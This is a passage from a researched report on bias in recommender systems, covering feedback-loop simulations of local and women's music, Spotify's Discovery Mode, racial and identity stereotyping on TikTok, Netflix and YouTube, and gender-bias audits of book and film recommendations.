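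Two of the six models haven't come up before. MultiVAE uses a neural network to compress a listener's history and predict what else belongs in it. LightGCN treats listeners and songs as a network, and adjusts each listener's vector using the songs and listeners connected to it. The table compares the results after 100 rounds with listeners' original histories. The changes are relative, so a fall from 18% to 9% would count as −50%.

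| Model | Local music in recommendations | American music in recommendations | Local music in histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular songs | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% |
| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% (not significant) | +0.5% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% (not significant) | +4.8% | +2.1% (not significant) |

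By the end, only about 11% of the songs NeuMF recommended were local, compared with 18% in the original histories. In the first round, every model except LightGCN already recommended a different share of local music from what people had played, so the loop didn't cause the whole fall. The shares for NeuMF and MultiVAE then moved further from the original. Those for ItemKNN and BPR seemed to move back towards it, so retraining can also reduce a bias.

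Results differed widely between countries. LightGCN had no significant overall effect, but it cut the share of local music in listeners' histories by 35% in Norway, 32% in the Netherlands, 30% in Australia and 21% in Canada, and raised it by 49% in Italy. Some samples were small, with 208 listeners from Norway and 222 from Italy.

ItemKNN also kept the overall local share steady, but it moved individual listeners further from their original mix of local, American and other music than any other personalised model did. Yet it kept them closest to their original mix of popular and obscure songs, so correcting popularity bias wouldn't necessarily protect local music.

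In many countries, the share of local music fell without a significant rise in the share of American music, which suggests that songs from other foreign countries replaced much of the lost local music. Lesota and colleagues think the local share may fall simply because there is little local music in the data to begin with.

### Why the simulations disagree

The models fill gaps in the data differently. With ItemKNN, a few Polish songs in someone's history can lead to more Polish songs, because the same people tend to play them. This may be why it raised the local share in Polish listeners' histories by 28.5%. NeuMF reduced local music almost as much as recommending the most popular songs to everyone. It was also the least accurate of the personalised models at the start, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.26 for ItemKNN. The researchers used default settings for every model, and a better-tuned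 NeuMF might have reduced local music less. Matrosova and colleagues found that retraining the same NeuMF model can even reverse its effect on local music.

The results of a simulation also depend on how it assumes listeners behave. In the simulation of local music, people never replayed a song or searched for one themselves. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) varied how often people followed recommendations, from never to always. They ran eight models for 24 simulated months on two datasets, one of Amazon purchases and one of old Last.fm listening by 366 people.

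In the Amazon data, following recommendations more often usually concentrated purchases on fewer products. Under the most extreme model, the Gini index was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. The effect was much smaller in the music data, where ItemKNN spread listening more evenly than the other models. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came mainly from people who already listened to it.

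Concentration rose more and more slowly on both datasets, as if approaching a limit. This pattern looks more like the first two columns of the earlier illustration than the third.

Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's consumption became less varied over time, however often people followed recommendations. They attribute this to the feedback loop. But the tests included people who never followed recommendations, so the recommender can't explain all of it. When the artificial users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were popular items or ones they had already consumed. That rule could narrow their choices even without a recommender.

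For artists' gender, the assumed listener seems to matter less. Ferraro and colleagues compared four simulated listeners. One played all ten recommended artists, one played each with a 50% chance, and one started at the top and might stop after any artist. The fourth behaved like the third but was 10% more likely to play men. The choice made little difference to women's exposure over five rounds of retraining. With the IALS model, the average position of the first woman hardly changed from round to round, even with the biased listener.

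This is evidence against a rapid downward spiral, at least for that model. It doesn't rule out a slow one, because five rounds add little to listening histories built up over years.

### Evidence from live services

Ranganathan and colleagues could change what millions of people saw on YouTube Music each day, which academic researchers cannot do. In one test in their 2026 paper, they multiplied the scores of recent releases to move them up the home page. People saw many more new releases in the first few days, but the increase then disappeared, and engagement with new releases did not change significantly over two weeks.

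The rest of the system had cancelled the boost. New songs were getting more views but not enough clicks to match, so the model learned to rank them lower when it was retrained. Separate rules pushed down anything people kept seeing without clicking, and these took effect even faster.

This is good evidence that a feedback loop operates in a real service and can undo a deliberate change within days. It doesn't prove that the new songs deserved more plays, since many listeners may not have wanted them. The researchers caution that two weeks is too short to reveal long-run effects on what people discover. A model this large also can't be trained only on the small share of users in an experiment, so the test couldn't show what would happen if a whole service made the change.

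The evidence that placement affects plays is stronger. Laqueyrerie and M'Barki (2025) tracked artists' streams before and after editors added their songs to playlists or dropped them. Established and less established artists gained by similar percentages when they were added and lost by similar percentages when they were dropped. If a playlist raises streams by 20%, an artist with a million streams gains 200,000 and one with 10,000 gains 2,000. The first artist still has 100 times as many streams, but the income gap between them grows. The study also found that editors put emerging artists on less popular playlists, in lower positions and for less time, which would widen the relative gap as well.

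Long-run evidence is scarcer. Writing about how platforms handle unfamiliar music, Knight points out that the platforms' experiments usually last weeks or months, while people can take years to appreciate a genre. A service that judges unfamiliar music after three months may drop it before people have had time to like it.

Market figures cover longer periods but can't isolate the effect of recommendations. Women's share of the world's top-streamed tracks nearly doubled between 2017 and 2024, according to WIPO, so any loop that worked against them was weaker than whatever raised their share. Australian songwriters' share of streams in Australia, meanwhile, fell by more than a third in five years. A compounding loop would produce a fall like that, but so would several other causes already discussed.

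### Income, contracts and giving up

The loop can continue outside the software, because exposure affects who can afford to keep making music. In April 2024, Spotify stopped paying royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year. *Sound Bias*, a study of the policy, says Spotify presented the change as a way to deter fraud and deal with tiny payments that never reached artists. The sums for any one track are small, but a song the software rarely recommends may now earn nothing.

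In 2025, 80 artists each generated more than $10 million in Spotify royalties, compared with one in 2015, and about 1,500 generated more than $1 million (Moderelli, 2026, *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report*). These counts would rise as the whole business grew, so they don't show whether money has become more concentrated.

Record labels can see streaming figures too. If they sign artists who already have high figures, they will pass over some whom the software rarely recommended, and those artists will also miss out on a label's marketing. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Women's share of new signings fell between 2023 and the first half of 2026, but that doesn't show whether labels based their decisions on streaming figures.

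Artists who give up are even harder to count. If women leave music more often because few people hear them, an audit that uses the available artists as its baseline won't detect this loss. To measure it, researchers would have to follow artists for years and compare those whose early songs were equally promising but got different amounts of exposure.

Total numbers show no general exodus of artists. *A Decade of Discovery* (Johansson, 2026) documents growth in the number of Swedish artists on Spotify and in their new releases between 2015 and 2025, along with a rise in listening to older music. But the total can grow even while artists from a particular group are leaving.

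Other artists may stay and imitate what the software promotes. Schnidman (2025) estimated an economic model of the music industry and used it to predict that, if Spotify recommended songs at random, new songs would be 33 seconds longer on average and vary more in length. This suggests that recommendations have encouraged songs that are shorter and more similar in length.

However, fewer songs would enter the market under random recommendations, and listeners would be 4% worse off. Recommending only popular songs, regardless of personal taste, would leave listeners 13% worse off, though the songs that did enter would earn higher profits. So personalised recommendations may reduce variety in some ways and still help more songs find an audience than either alternative would. These are predictions from a model, and they don't show which groups of artists would gain or lose.

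### Paying for exposure

Artists and labels can also use Spotify's Discovery Mode to seek more recommendations for songs they choose each month. In return, Spotify takes a 30% commission on recording royalties. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists radio, autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix as the settings where the scheme applies. Spotify's *Discovery Mode Self-Serve Terms and Conditions* does not guarantee any streams, playlist places or new listeners.

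The commission applies to all of a song's streams in those settings, including the ones it would have had anyway. At a constant royalty rate, a song needs about 43% more streams there to earn the same amount, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. It may break even with fewer if new listeners also play the song elsewhere, where Spotify takes no commission.

The scheme could also leave every participating artist worse off. Suppose ten similar songs compete for the same places and all ten join. Each may get the same exposure as before but only 70% of the royalties from it. Any artist who withdrew would risk losing exposure to the other nine songs. How often this happens depends on how many competing songs take part.

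A Spotify subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued the company in November 2025 and called its Discovery Mode "modern payola", after the old practice of paying radio stations to play records. She said she had long preferred music outside the mainstream but was recommended Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. Spotify replied in a statement carried by Rolling Stone India that Discovery Mode "doesn't buy plays" and that the company discloses it clearly. In April 2026 a federal judge sent the case to private arbitration because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*. The judge dismissed the class action claims without deciding whether her description of the recommendations was right.

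For artists who gain least from the loop, the entry rules may matter more than the commission. They need no upfront budget, but Spotify says on its help page that an artist may be eligible with at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs. Each song must have been out for at least 30 days, have at least 20 recent streams in the settings where the scheme applies, and already qualify for royalties. The artist's team must also be registered in a listed country, and the list includes Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil but not India, Kenya or Ghana. Some distributors may be able to enter songs by another route.

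## How do recommendations repeat stereotypes about race and identity?

Recommender systems can repeat stereotypes about creators, such as the idea that Black singers make R&B or that Indigenous musicians make traditional music. They can also repeat stereotypes about audiences, such as the idea that Black viewers want films with Black actors or that women want the biggest pop hits. Software can do this without any field for race or gender, because genre labels, shared audiences and viewing histories contain clues to both. The evidence is weaker than it is for women's share of recommendations. Much of the evidence on stereotyping comes from informal trials, leaked documents and lawsuits that judges dismissed early.

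A sensible guess about what someone wants to watch can become a stereotype. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the people who watch a certain comedy with a Black cast go on to watch another film with Black leads, compared with 20% of all viewers. If a new customer has watched only that comedy, a service has good reason to recommend more films with Black leads, and it will be right for seven in ten of these customers. The other three may simply have liked the jokes, but their recommendations are still based on what most of the comedy's viewers watch next. Their later choices can correct the guess only if the service also shows them other kinds of films.

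### Genre labels

The American music business sorted records by race long before streaming. The trade magazine Billboard had a "race records" chart until 1949, when it renamed the chart "rhythm and blues". From the 1970s, radio stations used "urban contemporary" for formats aimed mainly at Black listeners. When Tyler, the Creator won the Grammy for best rap album in January 2020, he complained that the awards put genre-bending work by Black artists in rap or urban categories. Later that year the label Republic Records stopped using the word "urban", and the Grammys' organisers removed it from one award's name.

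The British singer FKA twigs described the same habit among listeners. She told the Guardian in 2014 that people had said her music didn't fit any genre, until they saw her picture and started calling her an R&B singer.

A label like this matters most when a song is new and content-based methods have little other information about it. If a distributor files a Black singer's folk song under R&B, R&B fans will probably hear it first. Many will skip it, and those skips will count against the song. An Indigenous musician's synth-pop could have the same problem if it is filed under "world" or "traditional".

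Removing these labels also has drawbacks, because many artists choose to call their work R&B and the label helps listeners find them. A label is a problem when it reflects the singer's appearance more than the song. To measure how common this is, researchers could ask people to classify songs without knowing who made them, then compare the answers with the services' labels.

### Shared audiences

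Collaborative filtering can preserve the effects of genre labels even though it doesn't use them. Suppose a distributor files the first single by Lena, a Black folk singer, under R&B. Of her first 100 listeners, most find her through R&B playlists, 50 also play a certain R&B star, and 20 also play a certain folk star. Each star has 400 listeners. The similarity formula from Ana's example, applied to artists instead of listeners, gives Lena a similarity of 50/√(100 × 400), or 0.25, to the R&B star and 0.10 to the folk star. So the software recommends her mainly to R&B fans.

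Suppose the service shows her to 1,000 R&B fans, of whom 10% keep listening, and to 100 folk fans, of whom 30% do. Folk fans are three times as likely to keep listening, but she gains 100 R&B fans and only 30 folk fans. Her audience still looks like an R&B singer's, and correcting the genre label won't change that. A service that compared the two rates could discover her appeal to folk fans, as long as it showed her to enough of them.

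TikTok's account suggestions may work in a similar way. In 2020, Marc Faddoul, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that when he followed someone on the app, it suggested other people who looked much the same. He tried again with a fresh account. According to Vox's *There’s something strange about TikTok recommendations* (2020), following Black men led to suggestions of more Black men, and following white men with beards led to more white men with beards. The same happened with elderly people and young blonde women.

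Faddoul called his results anecdotal, and other people's attempts to repeat them had mixed success. When BuzzFeed News followed a woman who wears a hijab, the app suggested other women in hijabs, and following a Black woman brought up other Black women. But following Addison Rae, one of the app's biggest stars, brought up other members of the Hype House, a group of popular creators, instead of people who looked like her. When Vox's reporters tried it, some accounts led to lookalikes and others led to people who shared an interest, such as Broadway musicals or pets. At least one other user couldn't reproduce the pattern.

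A writer in Toronto later set up two new accounts for *The "Bubble Effect" Means You May Not See That Much Protest Content*, a BuzzFeed News article on the Black Lives Matter protests. Following a Black creator was again likely to lead to suggestions for other Black creators. None of these trials counted suggestions across a large sample of accounts, so they can't show how common the pattern was.

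TikTok said it couldn't replicate Faddoul's results and that its suggestions came from collaborative filtering. Faddoul accepted that this might explain what he saw but thought it more likely that the software was analysing profile pictures. Following new accounts that have no followers could help to separate the two explanations. Collaborative filtering would have no shared followers to use, so if TikTok still suggested lookalikes, the software was probably using the picture.

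Faddoul pointed out that either method could make it harder for creators of colour to gain followers if the most popular creators are white. Suppose Black creators are 20% of all creators but get 10% of follows, and each follow leads to one suggestion of someone of the same race. Black creators then get 10% of the suggestions, half the average per creator. Their share neither falls nor recovers from round to round, and people who follow only white creators never see Black creators among the suggestions.

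### Pictures chosen for each viewer

In October 2018, the writer Stacia L. Brown posted the picture Netflix had shown her for *Like Father*, a comedy starring the white actors Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. The picture showed two Black supporting actors, Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks. In posts that TheWrap reproduced, Brown guessed they had about ten minutes of screen time and 20 lines between them. She asked other Black subscribers whether Netflix did this to them too, and more examples appeared in the thread.

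A white writer at ScreenCrush then checked their own account. Netflix advertised *Mudbound* to them with a picture of only Garrett Hedlund, a white actor whom the film's official poster lists after three Black actors.

Netflix replied that it did not use demographics to choose artwork. In a statement quoted in Axios' *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018), the company said that it doesn't ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and that "the only information we use is a member's viewing history". Axios noted that the software might still have learned from that history that a viewer preferred certain genres or minority actors.

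In an account that Prototypr reposted, Netflix's engineers had already explained this kind of personalisation, using *Good Will Hunting* as an example. Someone who often watches romantic films might see a picture of Matt Damon with Minnie Driver, while a fan of comedies might see Robin Williams. The same method could easily choose pictures by the actors' race if people who have watched many films with Black actors click on pictures of Black actors more often.

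Suppose a service tests two pictures for a film, one of the white leads and one of Black supporting actors. Among viewers who have watched several films with Black leads, 4% click on the first picture and 6% on the second, so the service shows this group the second. Other viewers prefer the first picture and are shown that one. If the group includes 60% of Black subscribers and 10% of white ones, Black subscribers are six times as likely to see the picture that misleads viewers about who stars in the film, even though the service has no record of anyone's race.

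The choice of picture also depends on how the service measures success. Suppose 80% of the people who click on the picture of the leads finish the film, compared with 50% of those who click on the misleading picture. Then 3.2% of viewers finish the film with the first picture and 3% with the second, so a service that counted finished films would choose the accurate picture, even though one that counted clicks would choose the misleading one.

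In research from early 2014, Netflix found that artwork took up more than 82% of members' focus while they browsed, and that they spent an average of 1.8 seconds on each title. A misleading picture can therefore lead viewers to click before they read the description. It also makes the film's Black actors seem to have bigger roles than they do.

Queer viewers have made a similar complaint. Xtra's *How streaming services oversell queer content* describes its writer's suspicion that the thumbnails Netflix showed them made the catalogue look more queer than it was. The writer found that changing thumbnails had confused other people too.

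The screenshots show that Netflix displayed these pictures, but not how often or whether white viewers got them less often. Netflix also said that it changes its pictures regularly, so some of the examples could be due to chance. A better test would compare many accounts whose viewing histories have similar mixes of genres but different shares of films with Black leads.

### TikTok's instructions to moderators

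Nobody has to tell the software in these examples to treat a group differently, but TikTok did give its human moderators such instructions. Köver and Reuter found in documents obtained by the German news site Netzpolitik that the company told moderators to mark videos by disabled people and limit their reach. Queer and fat people were also on a list of "special users" whose videos had their reach capped regardless of content, because TikTok considered these users likely targets for bullying.

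TikTok told Netzpolitik that it had used this approach "at the beginning" to counter bullying, had never meant it as a long-term solution and had since changed the rules. But Netzpolitik's documents showed the rules were still in place in September 2019, according to Tubefilter (2019). Even if the aim was protection, the policy reduced the audience for possible victims' posts instead of dealing with the bullies.

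In March 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* reported on more documents, which included instructions to hold back posts by people whom the company considered too ugly, poor or disabled. Futurism quoted some of the listed traits, including "abnormal body shape" and "obvious beer belly". The stated reason was that videos with unattractive people or surroundings were not worth recommending to new users.

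According to The New Economy's *TikTok told moderators to suppress posts by the ‘ugly, poor and disabled’*, a TikTok spokesperson said that the company had dropped some of the rules and had apparently never applied others, and that the rules were meant to prevent bullying. Preventing bullying could explain the first set of rules, but it doesn't fit well with a passage about attracting new users.

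The documents are strong evidence that someone at TikTok wrote these instructions, but they don't show how many videos moderators held back or how many views the creators lost. Faddoul, who went on to run a project that monitors TikTok, told the Mozilla Foundation that no systematic research had checked the company's claim that the rules were outdated. The question came up again in October 2024, when MPR News' *Inside the TikTok documents* carried a report on internal documents that described boosting "attractive" people.

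Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users about how they thought its main feed worked. Participants believed that the algorithm suppressed content connected with marginalised identities, including race, disability, body size, class and being LGBTQ. The researchers called this belief the "identity strainer" theory. Some users tried to counteract the suppression, for example by engaging with posts they thought TikTok was hiding.

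Fifteen interviews can't show how common the belief is among TikTok's users or whether it is true. But the belief can have effects even if it is false. Creators who expect the software to bury videos about being Black or disabled may stop making them, and an audit of TikTok's recommendations would miss that part of the harm. Users who engage with posts to support them also change the data that the software learns from.

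### The lawsuits against YouTube

LGBTQ creators sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in August 2019, and Black and Hispanic creators did the same in June 2020. Both groups alleged that YouTube restricted their videos, or kept those videos from earning money, while leaving similar videos by others alone. These complaints were about moderation more than recommendations, but moderation also affects who can see a video. The second case mainly concerned Restricted Mode, a setting that schools and others use to hide videos that YouTube's software has tagged as unsuitable for some audiences.

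The LGBTQ creators first argued that YouTube had violated their right to free speech. The judge rejected this because YouTube is a private company, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Suit By LGBT Content Creators*. They also claimed discrimination under California's civil rights law. Law Street Media's *YouTube Secures Dismissal of Content Creators’ Gender and Sexual Identity Discrimination Claims* reports that this claim survived at first because the creators had described similar videos that YouTube treated better. But the judge then dismissed it under Section 230, a US law that protects websites from many lawsuits over users' posts. She later confirmed that decision, according to Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube*.

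The last part of the case ended in July 2023, when the judge dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the creators can't file the same claims again. By then YouTube's guidelines promised to apply its rules "to everyone equally", whatever a creator's background. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* that YouTube seems to have added this sentence in 2021, two years after the creators sued, so YouTube couldn't have broken the promise by the time they filed.

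The Black and Hispanic creators also relied on that sentence. In August 2023, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the sentence could be a binding promise, but found too little to suggest that YouTube had broken it (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint*, 2023). The creators' main evidence was a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted videos by users they described as white. However, 26 of the 58 unrestricted videos came from large corporations, which the creators counted as white without giving the judge a good reason.

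Many of the pairs were also poor matches. One compared a video about the casting of a Black actress as the Little Mermaid with a video of a man playing a holiday-themed video game. In another, the restricted video was a tutorial on how to look like Donald Trump that included jokes about the Ku Klux Klan, while the white creators' Trump tutorials had no such jokes. The judge thought only a few comparisons were even arguably fair, including some of boxing videos and gory Halloween make-up, but YouTube had imposed those restrictions before it made its promise.

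The chart would have been weak evidence even with better pairs. The people who made it chose restricted videos for one side and unrestricted videos for the other, which anyone could do for any group, since the software makes mistakes about all of them. A better test would compare how often the site restricts harmless videos by each group. If the true rates were 6% for Black creators and 3% for white creators, researchers would need about 750 randomly chosen harmless videos from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

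An argument in an earlier ruling in the same case has the opposite weakness. *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation* (Goldman) quotes the court's reasoning that many of the creators' videos were still available and could earn money, which counted against intentional discrimination. That is reasonable evidence against a deliberate ban. But at the rates above, 94% of harmless videos by Black creators would remain unrestricted even though YouTube wrongly restricted them twice as often as white creators' videos.

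In *Court Doesn't Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, Goldman doubts that statistics should be enough to win such a case, because moderation has no agreed baseline for "unbiased" and a large enough dataset will always contain some difference between groups. This is a good objection to comparing raw totals, since groups may post different kinds of videos. It is a weaker objection to a test that uploads the same video from many accounts and changes only the presenter's apparent race.

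Neither case established whether YouTube's software discriminates. The judge in the second case called the general idea "certainly plausible" but ended the suit before anyone could examine the software. Goldman expected both groups to appeal. The creators said that Google staff had admitted to biased filtering in 2017, but the judge found their account vague and too old to show much about the software YouTube was using by 2023.

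### Popular songs for women

Researchers have better data on stereotypes about women as listeners, because many Last.fm members gave their gender. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) used the records of 4,415 women and 15,557 men to see whether software pushed one group towards hits more than the other. The models trained only on which songs each person had played, not on their gender.

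For each listener, the researchers compared the songs in the listening history with an equally long list of recommendations. They measured the popularity of a song by its total plays in the dataset. One of their main measures was

change = (median popularity of recommendations − median popularity of history) / median popularity of history

If the middle song in a woman's history has 100 plays and the middle song in her recommendations has 150, the change is +50%. The table shows this change for the typical woman and man, along with an accuracy score that is higher when songs hidden from the model appear near the top of its recommendations. SLIM is like ItemKNN, but it learns how similar two songs are instead of using a fixed formula. VAE is a neural network of the same kind as MultiVAE.

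| Method | Change for women | Change for men | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | +793% | +716% | 0.171 | 0.197 |
| ALS (matrix factorisation) | +344% | +310% | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| SLIM | +87% | +104% | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| ItemKNN | +10% | +3% | 0.259 | 0.313 |
| BPR | +4% | −6% | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| Most popular songs | +1,257% | +859% | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Four of the five personalised methods shifted women's recommendations further towards popular songs than men's, while the fifth, SLIM, did the reverse. The choice of method mattered far more than gender, since ItemKNN barely changed the popularity of anyone's music while VAE multiplied it several times. All five methods were also less accurate for women, who were 22% of the listeners and made 17% of the plays.

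Part of the gap seems to come from how the researchers measured it. In the last row, everyone got the same ranking of popular songs, yet the change was much larger for women. This is probably because women's histories were shorter, averaging 101 songs compared with 153 for men. Their recommendation lists were also shorter, so they contained only songs near the very top of the ranking. The same effect could have enlarged the gap for VAE and ALS, which also strongly favoured hits. Using lists of equal length for everyone would avoid this problem.

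Women in this dataset also seem to have had more mainstream tastes than men already. When the researchers recommended songs at random, the median song was about 9% as popular as the median song in the typical woman's listening history, and about 14% as popular as the one in the typical man's. This implies that women's usual music was roughly one and a half times as popular as men's. If the four methods pushed women further toward popular songs, they exaggerated a modest average difference and brought it closer to a stereotype. This would harm women with niche tastes most, such as those who mostly listen to obscure metal, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

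### Audits nobody has published

No public audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often a major music or video service recommends creators of different races, creators with disabilities or Indigenous creators. The Australian playlist study of February 2025 classified artists by country, so it can't show whether Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander musicians did better or worse than other Australians. Language models are easier to test for stereotypes because researchers can change how a request describes a person and compare the answers.

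Missing data on creators' race is the main obstacle to auditing recommendations for racial bias. MusicBrainz doesn't record race, and guessing it from photographs would bring back the stereotypes an audit is meant to detect. Services could ask creators directly, but some would have good reason to refuse. TikTok, for example, kept a list of "special users" that labelled people as disabled, queer or fat, and used it to limit their audience.

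Independent researchers could instead ask creators to describe their identity in confidence and share the figures that services already give them on where their views or streams come from. Volunteers wouldn't represent all creators, but researchers could compare Black and white singers with similar genres, followings and release dates. If the Black singers got a smaller share of their streams from recommendations, or if the software recommended their folk songs mainly to R&B fans, the services would have a specific result to explain.

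## Do the same patterns appear in books, film and visual art?

The patterns seen in music appear only partly in books, film and visual art. When researchers tested recommenders on public book data, the share of recommendations that went to books by women was usually close to women's share of what people read, a share much higher than in music. Films directed by women had a tiny share to begin with and got even less exposure than their past ratings would suggest. In visual art, researchers know a good deal about who gets into museums and galleries, but very little about what software recommends.

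### Finding out who wrote a book

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) studied readers' records from Amazon and BookCrossing, a website for readers. Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) extended the work in a longer article with the same title, adding data from Goodreads, a social network for readers. Most figures below come from a 2019 preprint of that article, so the published figures may differ slightly. The datasets appeared between 2005 and 2018.

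The researchers grouped the editions of each book and took the first author listed in library records. They then looked up the name in VIAF, a directory that combines author records from libraries around the world. They accepted a gender if all the matching records that gave one agreed. Good cataloguers rely on explicit statements or the pronouns in an author's biography, and never guess from a name or photograph. But VIAF lists only "male", "female" or "unknown", so nonbinary authors are either missing or misgendered.

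The search often failed.

| Result of the search | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library record, or no author listed | 53% | 21% | 53% |
| Author not found in VIAF | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Gender missing or contradictory | 11% | 15% | 9% |
| Gender found | 29% | 58% | 35% |

The books whose author's gender the method couldn't identify tend to have few ratings. In the 2018 version of the study, the method identified the author's gender for 27% of Amazon's books, but those books had about 35% of the ratings. Nobody knows whether the method fails more often for books by women. For example, if women write most self-published novels and libraries hold few of them, the results understate women's share.

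Guessing authors' gender from their first names can produce very different results. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Recommender Systems with Explicit Feedback* (2021) used an online service to do this for Amazon books and discarded authors when the service's confidence was below 90%. That left 58,369 books by men and 58,220 by women, whereas Ekstrand and Kluver put women's share of Amazon's books at 31%. The two studies used different versions of the Amazon data, but the nearly even split probably reflects which books the researchers kept more than who writes books.

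### What people read and what the software recommended

Ekstrand and Kluver drew 1,000 readers from each dataset and had four recommenders pick 50 books for each reader. One recommender looked for similar readers and one for similar books. The other two were IALS and BPR, the forms of matrix factorisation also used in the music tests. This table shows women's share of the books whose author's gender was known, when the recommenders used only records of which books people had read or shelved, not star ratings.

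| Dataset | Available books | Average reader's books | Recommendations, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31% | 39% | 37% to 40% |
| BookCrossing | 41% | 41% | 39% to 45% |
| Goodreads | 38% | 45% | 42% to 49% |

With every method, women's share stayed within about five percentage points of the average reader's. The method based on similar books lowered women's share on Amazon but raised it on the other two sites.

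In the 2018 paper, a version of matrix factorisation called FunkSVD gave women only 13% of its recommendations on BookCrossing, although women wrote 41% of the average reader's books. But it recommended just 140 different books to 1,000 people, so it was hardly personalising its recommendations. IALS, the version in the later study, gave women 41%. The 13% is therefore better evidence that FunkSVD didn't work on sparse data than that matrix factorisation in general under-recommends women.

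### Why books start closer to balance

Women wrote 22.7% of the books in the US Library of Congress whose author's gender is known. (The 2018 paper gives 29.2%, but this seems to be the number of women's books divided by men's. Its own counts give 22.6%.) Women's share is similar in music, where they were 21.7% of the artists in the data that Ferraro and colleagues used in 2024.

The difference between books and music appears in what people choose. Books by women received 48% of all Goodreads ratings and shelf additions, about twice their share of the library's books, while music by women made up about a quarter of listening. Bands don't explain the low share in music, because it was equally low in data that covered only solo artists.

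Part of the gap must come from the library's many technical and academic works, which few people add to a Goodreads shelf. The mix of readers probably matters too. Publishers have long noticed that readers tend to choose authors of their own gender, so a site with many women members would have more ratings for books by women.

Bologna, Lundberg and Wilkens (2025), in *Causal Effect of Character Gender on Readers’ Preferences*, found in an experiment with 3,000 people that the main character's gender had almost no effect on which books they preferred. This is evidence against a popular explanation for the matching, that men avoid stories about women. The experiment varied the character's gender but not the author, so readers could still prefer authors of their own gender. Genre, marketing and earlier recommendations could also produce the match.

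### How much of a reader's own leaning gets through

An average of 40% could mean that everyone gets 40% women, or that some readers get 10% and others 70%. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore estimated how each reader's share of women affected the share in that reader's recommendations. They used the equation

ln(q/(1 − q)) = b + s × ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is women's share of the books a person has read and q is their share of the recommendations. The slope s measures how much of the reader's leaning gets through. If s is 1 and b is 0, the software passes it on exactly. If s is 0, everyone gets about the same share whatever they read.

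The next table uses their estimates for Amazon to calculate what three readers would typically get. "Poisson factorisation" is another relative of matrix factorisation.

| Method | Reader with 20% women | Reader with 50% women | Reader with 80% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar books, star ratings ignored | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| Similar readers, star ratings ignored | 25% | 47% | 70% |
| Poisson factorisation, star ratings ignored | 35% | 44% | 54% |
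| Similar books, star ratings used | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| Similar readers, star ratings used | 26% | 36% | 47% |
| Poisson factorisation, star ratings used | 35% | 40% | 45% |

In the first row, someone who mostly reads books by women is mostly recommended books by women. In the fifth row, less than half of the same person's recommendations are by women, while someone who mostly reads men gets slightly more women than before. The software pulls the share of women in both readers' recommendations towards a point well below 50%, so it changes the recommendations most for people who read a lot of women. FunkSVD had a slope of only about 0.01, so the share of women in a person's reading had almost no effect on the share it recommended.

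Methods that used star ratings also did worst in the later study. On Goodreads, books by women made up 36% of the recommendations from the method based on similar readers, compared with 45% of the average reader's books. But that method's accuracy score was less than a thousandth of what it scored without star ratings, so a bookshop would be unlikely to use it. None of these tests involved the recommendations that Amazon or Goodreads actually showed people.

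### Women who direct films

The film tests use ratings from MovieLens, a research website where people rate films and get recommendations. *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation* (Marras, Boratto and colleagues, 2022) used the same million ratings, from around 2000, as the simulation of women viewers described earlier. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* used ten million ratings of about 10,000 films. Both papers measured exposure in lists of ten with the usual logarithmic curve and trained the recommender by pairwise comparison, as BPR does.

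| Women directors' share | One million ratings | Ten million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Films available | 10% | 6.0% |
| Ratings | 7% | 3.9% |
| Exposure in recommendations | 5% or 6% | 2.8% |

(Marras and colleagues give both 5% and 6% for the smaller dataset.) Viewers rate women's films less often than men's, and the recommender then gives women's films less exposure than those ratings would justify. In the larger dataset, women's exposure is 28% below their share of ratings and 53% below their share of films.

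A test on 15 artificial datasets helps explain the second loss. The researchers varied how many items a minority group supplied and how often people chose them. The group's share of the software's relevance scores followed its share of past choices, even when it supplied many more of the items. The group lost more exposure than it lost places on the list. The researchers suggest that lower scores push a small group's items towards the bottom of the top ten or out of it.

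This is clearer evidence of amplification than most of the music audits provide, but it is narrow. Three researchers worked on both papers, both used similar software, and the numbers are small enough that a few popular films could change them noticeably. MovieLens members may not be typical viewers, either.

### Who counts as a film's creator?

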